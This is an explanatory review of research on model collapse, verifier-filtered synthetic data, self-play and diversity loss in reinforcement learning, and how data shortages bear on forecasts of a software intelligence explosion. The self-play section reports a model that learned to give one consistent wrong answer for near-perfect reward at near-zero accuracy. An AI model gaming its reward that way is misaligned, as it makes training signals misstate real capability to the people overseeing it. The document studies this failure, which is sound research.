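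The more useful test for AI research would be to train a model on software engineering decisions, which are plentiful and easy to label, and see whether it makes better research decisions. Pan and colleagues had the data for this, but they trained and tested their student model only on the engineering questions, not on the 112 research questions.

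## Does training on its own outputs make a model worse?

Training on its own outputs can make a model worse. If a developer trains each model on an unselected sample of the previous model's outputs and discards the older data, the models get worse, and mathematicians can prove this in simple cases. Keeping the older data limits the damage. Using an accurate check to select outputs can make the models improve instead, though their outputs may still become less varied, which has a different cause.

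### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with some mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A developer measures n people, fits a bell curve to the measurements, and discards them. The developer then draws n artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats.

The usual way to fit the curve is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the data most probable. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate comes out slightly low, at (1 − 1/n) times the right value on average. After k rounds, the expected share of the original variance is

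(1 − 1/n)ᵏ.

With n = 100, about 37% remains after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. With n = 10,000, 99% remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a percentage loss outweighs an equal percentage gain. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. The table gives approximate figures for n = 100 after 100 rounds.

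| Estimate of the variance | Average over many runs | Typical (median) run |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 37% | 13% |
| Bias removed | 100% | 36% |

Rare words disappear first when a model trains on its own outputs. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that only learns how often each word occurs. By their bounds, a word that appears 10 times in a large original text has a 10% to 26% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. Once a word is missing from one round's sample, no later model can produce it.

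### Replacing the old data or keeping it

Most of the worry about training language models on their own outputs goes back to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper distinguishes early model collapse, in which a model loses the rare parts of the original data, from late collapse, in which its outputs barely resemble that data and often vary much less.

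In the main experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation of each passage in the training set, and these continuations became the training set for the next generation. Later generations were worse at predicting real text. They also wrote some passages that the first model would never have produced, because each generation learned the errors of the one before. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly.

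The mathematical results showing that models get worse when trained on their own outputs assume that each generation is trained only on the previous generation's output, that the sample size is fixed, and that nobody selects the good examples. But AI companies still have their old data when they train a new model.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the effect of keeping the old data when training on model outputs. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set of stories as large as the original set. They then trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. Error on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were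 added.

They could prove a version of this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If new data replaces old, the error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If data accumulates, it is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the first model's error, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The i-th generation's data makes up only 1/i of the training set, so its noise shifts the fit by 1/i as much, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in one case and 1.63 times in the other. The size of the training set is not the whole explanation. If the developer generates an equally large set entirely from the latest model, the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically.

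Even with accumulation, the error of a model that generates pictures of faces kept rising slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also did no filtering, which they describe as a pessimistic assumption. The more serious limitation is that the argument from cheap verification requires each model to help produce a better one. In the regression, accumulation limits the damage, but no later model is ever better than the first.

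In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) find eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, across 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline from synthetic text on the internet unlikely, partly because of how long it would take. In a simple model where new data replaces old, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the amount of data, so with the internet's stock of text it would take trillions of generations. But they expect some loss of rare data and variety, and say that nobody knows how much. Their estimate is for pretraining on the whole internet. A company training a model on a narrow skill may have only a few hundred examples, and with so few, rare approaches can disappear within a few rounds.

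### What a check adds

In all of this work, the models trained on whatever their predecessors happened to produce. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, put a verifier between the generator and the training set. They too use linear regression, where each example has inputs x and an answer

y = x·θ* + noise,

and the model has to estimate the true weights θ*. It makes its first estimate from a small set of real examples. In each later round, it generates answers, the verifier accepts some of them, and the developer fits a new model to those alone.

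The verifier has its own idea of the weights, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

The left side is the distance between the generated answer and the answer the verifier's weights θ_c would give. The right side is the tolerance, where ‖x‖ is the size of the inputs, σ_c allows for noise, and a smaller r makes the verifier stricter. The model receives only the pass or fail result for each example, not θ_c. The verifier's bias Δ is the distance between θ_c and θ*.

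Suppose the real examples, by chance, led the model to set one weight too high. Its generated answers will also tend to be too high. An accurate verifier rejects more of the high answers than the low ones, so the next fit sets the weight lower. Filtering reduces the variance, the part of the error that comes from chance in the original data. But it also pulls the model toward θ_c, which adds bias if θ_c is wrong. One round helps when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias and there are enough accepted examples to keep new noise small.

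Yi and colleagues prove that over many rounds, the model converges to θ_c, provided the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point. Without a verifier, more synthetic data can prevent noise from building up, but nothing moves the model toward the truth.

A simplified version with a single weight shows the consequences. Assume that the model's first estimate is right on average, with an expected squared error of 1, and that each round with unlimited synthetic data removes 20% of its distance from θ_c. After k rounds the expected squared error is

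0.8²ᵏ + (1 − 0.8ᵏ)²Δ².

| Rounds | Unbiased verifier (Δ = 0) | Mild bias (Δ = 0.5) | Strong bias (Δ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3.20 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

With mild bias, the error reaches its lowest value, 0.20, at round 7 and then rises slowly. A developer who stopped there would have a model more accurate than the verifier, whose squared error is 0.25. With strong bias, the first round still reduces the error, so an early improvement doesn't show that the verifier is good enough for many rounds.

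Yi and colleagues trained a generator of handwritten digits on only 500 real pictures, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. In each round, they kept the 10% of generated pictures of each digit that looked most realistic to a verifier, a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. After 40 rounds, the best generator scored 21.17 on a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. When they retrained without the verifier, the pictures degraded badly.

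The verifier in the best run had trained on all 60,000 real pictures, so the generator indirectly got information from them. Verifiers trained on fewer pictures produced smaller gains, an early plateau, or a decline.

The second experiment had a 135-million-parameter language model summarise news articles. The researchers scored each summary by how many words it shared with a human-written one and retrained the model on the top 12.5%. Scores on new articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while retraining without the filter led to no meaningful improvement over 15 rounds. This filter also relied on human data, since it needed a human summary of every article. Both experiments show that a filter can pass knowledge to a model through accept-or-reject decisions, but only knowledge the filter already contains.

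### Exact checks and model judges

In the regression, θ_c is a complete answer, so a model that converges to it can end up no better than the verifier. A proof checker, by contrast, contains only rules for telling whether a proof is valid, and these rules work equally well on proofs that no person or model has yet found. Training a model to meet its standard therefore doesn't limit the model's ability in this way. The checker also has essentially no bias about validity. But it accepts trivial theorems as readily as important ones, so it doesn't keep a model working on useful problems.

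A language model acting as judge is much closer to Yi and colleagues' biased verifier. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, tested nine models on 150 examples in which the length, formatting or tone of an answer could mislead a judge. Without a rubric, the models averaged between 36% and 54% accuracy, roughly the same as guessing between two answers. With a rubric, they averaged between 64% and 84%. The examples were deliberately difficult, so these are not error rates for ordinary answers. Still, a model trained for many rounds on the verdicts of a judge that favors long answers will drift toward producing them.

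Yu and colleagues also describe a mathematics model that trained repeatedly on answers selected from its own output without an answer key. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds either improved the score little or lowered it. This pattern resembles the column for mild bias.

The theorem applies only in part to the systems AI companies use, because reinforcement learning doesn't just keep acceptable examples. It also favours outputs that the verifier scores too highly, as happened when Lin and colleagues left their predictor uncorrected. The result can then be worse than the verifier's own estimates.

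The other difference favours the developer. Yi and colleagues hold θ_c fixed, but a developer can move it closer to the truth during training, as Lin and colleagues did by giving their predictor new experimental results. Moving θ_c also moves the limit on the model.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and rank the signals used in self-improvement from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the systems with the best-demonstrated improvement tend to use signals near the top, as one would expect from the theorem.

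### Filtering the tasks

In self-play, where a model writes its own tasks, bad tasks can do as much harm as bad answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Survive or Collapse*, using a design like Absolute Zero's. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, and a filter admitted only programs that gave the same output twice.

The researchers varied the rewards as well as the filter. They rewarded the solver either for matching the program's real output or only for agreeing with its other attempts at the same task. They rewarded the proposer more for tasks the solver got wrong, checking the solver's answers against either the real output or the output the proposer had stated. The table shows final accuracy at predicting outputs, for Python and for a miniature language of 15 operations in which every valid program returns a single whole number.

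| Filter | Proposer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python | Miniature language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Real output | Real output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
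| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, removing the filter ruined the model under every combination of rewards. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its reward was nearly perfect and its accuracy was nearly zero. It could not recover because every attempt received the same reward.

Solvers rewarded for giving the real output failed for a different reason. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output changes from run to run or depends on how the computer displays decimals, so the "real output" was partly arbitrary. The miniature language cannot produce such programs, and these solvers stayed near their starting accuracy in it even without the filter. The finding that solvers collapse under every reward therefore applies to Python and other settings where a task can lack a definite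 answer.

With the filter on, rewarding agreement among attempts worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers. This surprising result presumably depends on the task, since the answer most attempts agree on is often right when a program has one definite output. The reward still matters when the filter is good. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, the instructions were sound, but a model that graded its own answers became worse at following them.

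Pu and colleagues also report a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement among its attempts, the Python model collapsed faster if the proposer was judged by real outputs than if it was judged by its own claims, although one would expect real outputs to help. Their explanation is that a proposer judged by real outputs writes clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts agree most easily, and the solver's reward doesn't require the agreed answer to be right. With the filter on, the same pair of rewards reached 67%. In the miniature language, the pair that used real outputs finished higher, at 38% against 18%, so the paradox may not be general.

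A filter doesn't have to be perfect, but small errors in it are hard to detect. In experiments with the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues let through a fraction of the programs that should have failed. At 5%, the solver's reward during training was already drifting away from its true accuracy, but accuracy on test programs had barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Between 20% and 40%, test accuracy fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. At 40%, the average over a broader set of tests was still slightly above its starting value, so a company that watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

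In another run, the researchers used a strict filter for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a strict filter throughout. This run also did much worse than the one with a 5% leak from the start, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

Even with the strict filter, the model stopped improving once the solver had exhausted the old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. This was the same shortage of suitable new tasks, and loosening the filter did not relieve it.

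### Losing variety when every reward is right

Even when the tasks are sound and the check never errs, training can narrow what a model does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a feedback loop. Training makes successful attempts more likely, so the model concentrates on fewer approaches. As a result, it explores less, finds fewer new successes, and reinforces even fewer approaches. Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices and tends to fall during training.

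Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 50% of its attempts and by another, equally valid method in 2%. In a group of eight attempts, the second method fails to appear 85% of the time. Training then reinforces only the first method, and the second becomes even rarer. This can happen even when every answer is checked correctly, because the reward depends only on whether the answer is right and not on how unusual the method is. Si and colleagues saw this kind of narrowing when their model trained on the results of AI experiments.

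Lower entropy is not always bad. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that the lost variety could be errors, different wordings of the same solution, or distinct correct strategies, and that researchers have not settled which. The paper uses the term "harmful collapse" only when a model loses distinct successful strategies and also performs measurably worse, either by solving fewer problems over many attempts or by handling unfamiliar problems less well.

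### New abilities or more reliable ones

The downside shows up in pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability s per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For example, a model might start with s = 0.3 on half of a test's problems and s = 0.02 on the other half. Training might then raise s to 0.9 on the first half but make the model stop using the rare method that solved the second half.

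| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nearly three times as good in one attempt and half as good in 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily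 fell.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made the models better at finding solutions already within their reach but did not teach them new ways to reason. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly everything the trained model could. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found at least one sound attempt for most of them. Increasing the randomness of the trained model's choices until its entropy matched the original's recovered only part of the loss in the range of problems it could solve. Training on worked solutions from a stronger model did extend that range.

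One reason for the pattern is that a problem the model never solves produces no successes to reinforce. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) adds that most training effort goes to problems that no longer need it. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the model is already almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. On two difficult benchmarks, the paper's modified method improved results averaged over all the numbers of attempts tested. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with evolution strategies, a different kind of training, could solve a wider range of problems than models trained with GRPO. Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the training method rather than from rewarding correct answers.

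Researchers still dispute whether RLVR can add abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that without an outside source of exploration, it mainly changes how often a model produces what it could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a well-chosen sequence of tasks can take a model past its original limits. It reasonably proposes testing whether the trained model solves problems that the original could not solve in the same large number of attempts. Jana and colleagues' success with easier variants of problems their model had never solved lends support to this view. But as late as October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) described the question as still debated.

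For long tasks, the distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one matters less than it might seem from the dispute. If a task has 500 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would need over 100 billion attempts, on average, to succeed once. If training raises its reliability to 99.5% per step, it would need about 12. The original model could in principle do the task, but no company could have run it enough times to expect a success. Yue and colleagues tested single problems with short answers, on models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. They themselves suggested that agents interacting with an environment over many turns might learn more.

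Narrowing could still cause trouble for a developer training successive models. Each round of training needs at least a few correct attempts at problems the model usually fails, and narrowing removes these successes. The developer can slow the loss by rewarding variety, as Lin and colleagues did, or by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model each round, as Wilf and colleagues did. A successor pretrained on human text also starts with the variety of that text. But if much of its data is the previous model's accepted work, any method that model had stopped using will be rare or missing, and checking the work for correctness won't bring it back.

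## What does this change in forecasts of a software intelligence explosion?

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion generally leave out how AI systems would produce their training data. Forecasters estimate how quickly AI software has improved and how much research that took, and then work out what happens when AI does the research. Resource-intensive checks, flawed checks and the loss of variety in training affect these forecasts only through a few broad parameters.

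### A model of accelerating progress

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) presents a fairly simple model. It begins when AI can do all of AI research, and each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. Hardware stays fixed from then on. Software counts as doubled when improvements are as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

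Doubling software therefore doubles the research labour available. The pace of progress less than doubles, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work and because experiments also need computing power. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 2^p, so with p = 0.3, progress is about 1.23 times as fast.

Meanwhile, improvements become harder to find. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research labour spent so far doubles. Combining the two effects gives

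next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which makes the exponent negative. Forethought's median estimates are p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, and it considers values of r from 0.4 to 3.6. The table holds p at 0.3 and r constant.

| r | Each doubling time relative to the last | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | Halves every 2.2 doublings of software |
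| 1 | 1.00 | Stays the same |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | Doubles every 20 doublings |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | Doubles every 5.6 doublings |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | Doubles every 4.6 doublings |

Forethought's full model assumes a limit to how good software can get, and lowers r by the same amount with each doubling so that it reaches 0 at the limit. Starting from 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. In the median case, progress therefore speeds up slightly for a while and then slows down.

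Most of the speed in that case comes from the initial jump, when AI takes over the research. Forethought estimates that software progress would jump to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. It estimates that software had been doubling about every three months, so at the median the first doubling would take 11 days. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to hardware, so an eightfold speed-up in software alone gives four years of progress per year. Running the model many times with randomly drawn parameters gave a 57% chance of at least three years of progress in one year and an 18% chance of at least ten.

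Forethought reached its median for r through a long series of adjustments to an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It first raised the estimate to about 4, because better training also makes models more capable and because developers keep improving models after pretraining. It then lowered the estimate to 1.2, mainly because hardware would stop growing and improvements should get harder to find.

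None of these adjustments accounts for data. Forethought counts techniques for procuring good data as software, so in its model, data keeps improving along with everything else. Forethought acknowledges that the model does not represent how synthetic data generation might work. It saw no reason to think this biases the results in a particular direction, but mentions that AI companies may have to use a lot of computation to generate high-quality data, which they did not need to do in the past.

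If a lack of data makes every doubling take 50% longer, r is unchanged, but the effect is the same as an initial speed-up of 5.3 instead of 8. That alone reduces the forecast from four years of progress per year to 2.7, which is below the three-year threshold. If a lack of data delays later doublings more than earlier ones, it lowers r, and progress may not accelerate at all.

### The time it takes to retrain

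AI systems can discover a better training method in days, but they only benefit from it once someone has used it to train a new model. In a variant of its forecasting model, Forethought assumes that each time the pace of progress doubles, the length of a training run must halve to keep up. To achieve this, the AI company uses one extra doubling of software to make training faster instead of making the AI better. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after N doublings of software, it now doubles after N + 1.

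This matters little when N is already large. At r = 1.2, the pace doubles every 21 doublings instead of every 20. At r = 2.5, it doubles every 6.6 doublings instead of every 5.6. The chance of three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. The chance of ten years of progress in one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without it.

It seems odd that retraining would make fast progress slightly more likely. One possible reason is that the variant also lets the company lengthen training runs when progress slows, so it loses less speed. But random variation between simulations could explain most of the difference, since the main run of the model, which also had no retraining, gave 57% and 18%.

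Retraining could be a bigger problem than a small effect in this model suggests, because the variant assumes that a company can always use better software to shorten training runs. That may not hold for reinforcement learning on real experiments, for instance, because the results may be hard to get sooner.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, found a larger effect when it changed its own model to simulate the leading company's training runs. The change makes a very fast takeoff less likely, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing people at everything. Halstead suspects that the model omits other steps that have to happen one after another, so takeoff lasts at least six months in a quarter of the simulations behind Halstead's personal forecast.

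### Quantity, quality and coverage

In September 2026 Davidson examined whether a lack of data could stop the explosion that such models describe. Forethought's essay distinguishes shortages of quantity (more data like the data a company already has), quality (better examples of the same skills) and coverage (examples of skills missing from its data).

Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to be a problem during the explosion. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a company could not train on vastly more data. Zeng and colleagues found with their adjustable environments that a model needs new tasks as it masters the old ones, but in Davidson's terms harder tasks are a matter of data quality.

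Data is more likely to delay the start of the explosion. Davidson thinks companies may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, because skills learned in reinforcement learning still seem to carry over only to similar tasks. They could record what their researchers do on screen, or build RL environments for one research task after another. Forethought's growth model starts after this work is finished, so a delay of several years would not change its percentages.

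### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that companies can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering out worse material brings a dataset closer to this ceiling. Companies also pay for new data near the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples, and the start-up Mechanize makes RL environments out of real software.

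Above the ceiling, AI systems have no better human work to find or copy. They would have to produce better examples by thinking for a long time, and design environments that teach them to write better software than any that exists. Davidson expects this to be harder but possible, because setting a difficult problem and checking the answers is easier than solving it. Forethought gives the example of an expert who builds an environment for a task they can verify but cannot do.

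Davidson's answer therefore depends on how easily results can be checked. The ceiling should matter least for work such as making a program faster, where a test can confirm a result that no person could have produced. Choosing research projects should be affected most, because a company that learns good choices from experts has no quick way to recognise a better one.

How much the ceiling slows progress depends on how much of past progress came from data. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, data accounted for about two-thirds of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same share holds for software progress in general, and data improves half as fast above the ceiling, each step of progress would take about 50% longer. If data stopped improving, each step would take nearly three times as long.

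Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, partly because data in many fields has already been getting closer to the ceiling, and progress there may not have slowed. In OpenAI's measurements on its own code, errors have fallen faster since early 2026, which fits this view. But code is one of the easiest things to check, so the measurements are weak evidence about fields where checks are poor.

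The essay's main claim is that the ceiling slows progress only once. Forethought imagines an explosion that takes 4 months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. With the ceiling, these steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. The second step is still much faster than the first, because the lack of better human data slows both by the same factor.

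Davidson also describes how passing the ceiling could make progress accelerate more. If data has become a little harder to improve with each step towards the ceiling, past trends already include a slowdown that would end once AI passed it. Estimates of r based on those trends would then be too low. Davidson considers this less likely, because copying human work and making something better seem to be different kinds of task.

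### The paradigm tax

The other problem Davidson expects is coverage. When AI first contributes as much to AI research as human researchers, it will probably still learn much less efficiently than they do. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. These models know current methods well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them.

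If AI invents something as important as the Transformer, there will be no existing writing about it for models to learn from. The AI could write a paper about the new method and add it to the next model's training data, but current models learned about the Transformer from more than one paper. AI systems would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, which takes computation. A company could avoid unfamiliar methods, but it would miss some of the best ones. A model may be as good as human researchers at methods it has read about and worse than them at methods it has invented, and Forethought calls the resulting loss of speed a "paradigm tax".

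The tax may be smaller than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that a model became much better at predicting the results of experiments when its prompt included a few hundred records of other experiments, with no further training. An AI company would have such records for any method it invented. However, the experiments in the study mostly varied methods that people had already written about, so they do not test how well a model can learn a method that people have not written about.

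Davidson gives two reasons why the tax would not stop acceleration. First, every new paradigm starts with no human writing about it, so the tax should be about the same each time. Second, AI companies can work on methods that learn from fewer examples, and once these are good enough, the tax disappears.

A reader who commented on Forethought's newsletter doubts that progress can accelerate before then, because researchers have to keep developing taste for new methods from very little experience as the frontier moves, and AI that learns inefficiently would fall behind. Davidson partly answers this in footnotes. While AI is only as productive as human researchers, people will keep doing the parts of the work that have little data. Without them, AI would have to compensate with constant testing and a great deal of thinking. This makes an initial speedup plausible, but it is a weaker reason to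 expect continued acceleration, because human researchers cannot keep getting faster.

### Missing data and scarce experts

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) mostly accepts that AI may automate AI research, but he thinks data problems will add years to the time it then takes to produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most work gives it nothing to practise on. For example, the internet has plenty of advice about running a company but no step-by-step record of someone doing it. Reed compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

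A more efficient learning algorithm does not help if the relevant data does not exist. Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. AI systems in a data centre could not tell whether they were improving at a task they did not yet understand. Some information, such as which product customers will prefer, does not exist until customers choose. Programming is Reed's main exception, because code is the work itself rather than a description of it.

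Programming is also a large part of AI research, so the essay's argument is a weaker objection to a software intelligence explosion than to rapid automation of the whole economy. But Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would slow the automation of AI research too. That work includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of research projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of the knowledge it requires isn't written down.

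Reed thinks recording people at work would not solve the problem quickly. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, collecting enough data would take months. The first attempt to train on it would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. Reed expects such delays to add up to several years.

For AI research, Davidson replies that AI companies have access to their own offices. An explosion that uses existing hardware doesn't require chip manufacturing, one of Reed's examples. For the rest of the economy, Forethought argues that AI would only need to discover a learning algorithm that works in many fields. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess is bad at Go. Researchers could develop an algorithm on one set of digital tasks and test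 it on very different ones, such as a video game and specialised accounting software, and then on a few real jobs.

Reed doubts that AI could tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems. Reed and Davidson disagree here about verification, specifically whether performance on new digital tasks is a good check of how well an algorithm will learn elsewhere. Davidson thinks it is, but neither offers a measurement that settles the question. Davidson's position is stronger for AI research because so much of the work is digital. Reed's objection is more persuasive for skills such as directing a research programme over several years, because even an AI company has few complete examples of them.

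Peter McIntyre, the chief executive of Trajectory Labs, describes an existing shortage of experts who can design certain RL environments. His company builds environments for several leading AI companies. Some of them train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Designing these tasks takes experts in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". He also says that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

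Davidson expects money to overcome such shortages, telling Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year. But more money cannot quickly create more top experts, so a better answer to McIntyre is that AI can do more of the work. DeepSeek's task-writing agents still start from human code and work sessions, which suggests that AI can get more training tasks from each expert's work but still needs experts.

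### Constant and growing handicaps

Davidson's conclusion about acceleration holds only if the handicap is the same proportion of every step. To illustrate how much this condition matters, suppose that the first step of an explosion takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The table shows the length of each step in months, without a handicap and with three kinds of handicap.

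| Step | No handicap | Every step 50% longer | Handicap grows 1.5-fold per step | Two months added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |
| All steps | 40 | 60 | No limit | No limit |

If every step takes 50% longer, the total rises from 40 months to 60, but each step is still 0.7 times as long as the last. Davidson's reasoning is correct in this case. But if the delay compounds, so that the first step takes 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the second 1.5² times and so on, the ratio between steps becomes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Each step is then 5% longer than the last, so progress slows down.

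Work that only people can do may add a fixed delay to each step. If experts need two months to build and check the environments for each new generation of models, steps can keep getting shorter, but none can take less than two months. Those two months are a small part of a 14-month step and almost half of a five-month one. AI would have to take over the experts' work before progress could continue to accelerate.

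The paradigm tax probably grows at first and then levels off. The first new method makes only a little human writing obsolete. Once AI has also replaced the programming languages, training algorithms and model designs, little relevant human writing remains to become obsolete. If the handicap in the example grows 1.5-fold per step for three steps and then stays at that level, the steps take 103 months in total instead of 40. Progress eventually accelerates, but for the first 57 months there is no sign that it will.

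The compute needed for checking might not grow fast enough to stop acceleration. Many checks need less compute as software improves, because a small training run can reach a given capability with less. Others need more as gains shrink, because smaller gains are harder to distinguish from seed noise. If the typical gain shrank by 18% per step, the number of runs needed would grow 1.5-fold per step, as in the example. But researchers have been looking for ever smaller gains for years, so estimates of r from past research already include some of this growth. Only faster growth than in the past would push r below those estimates.

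In Forethought's median case, where r = 1.2, a handicap that grows by just 3.5% with each doubling of software is enough to cancel the acceleration. At r = 2.5, it would have to grow by 13%. Forethought spreads r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives a 58% chance that r starts above 1. If growing data costs lowered every value of r by a fifth, that chance would fall to 48%, and if they halved every value, it would fall to 27%.

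Davidson does consider it possible that r is only half the estimate, but for a different reason. Some improvements help only when a company also trains larger models, which it could not do with fixed hardware. Forethought says this could "very plausibly" prevent an explosion and classifies it as a shortage of computing power, not of data. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a company that wants to train AI researchers on the results of large experiments needs computing power to run them.

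### How the AI Futures Project treats judgment

The AI Futures Project's model has separate parameters for research taste. One is how quickly AI's taste improves. Another is how much more a top human researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's, which the project's forecasters put at about four times in August 2026. They assumed that data improves in proportion to algorithms. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Eli Lifland thinks that modelling data separately would probably make the forecast a little later, at least if synthetic data is hard to rely on.

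Lifland and Halstead based their estimates of taste partly on an evaluation by P-Zero Research. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks whose results can be verified. But the same model was close to chance when Baig and colleagues had it judge proposals for AI safety research. The model may therefore have good taste where outcomes are easy to measure and poor taste elsewhere, which a single number for taste cannot represent.

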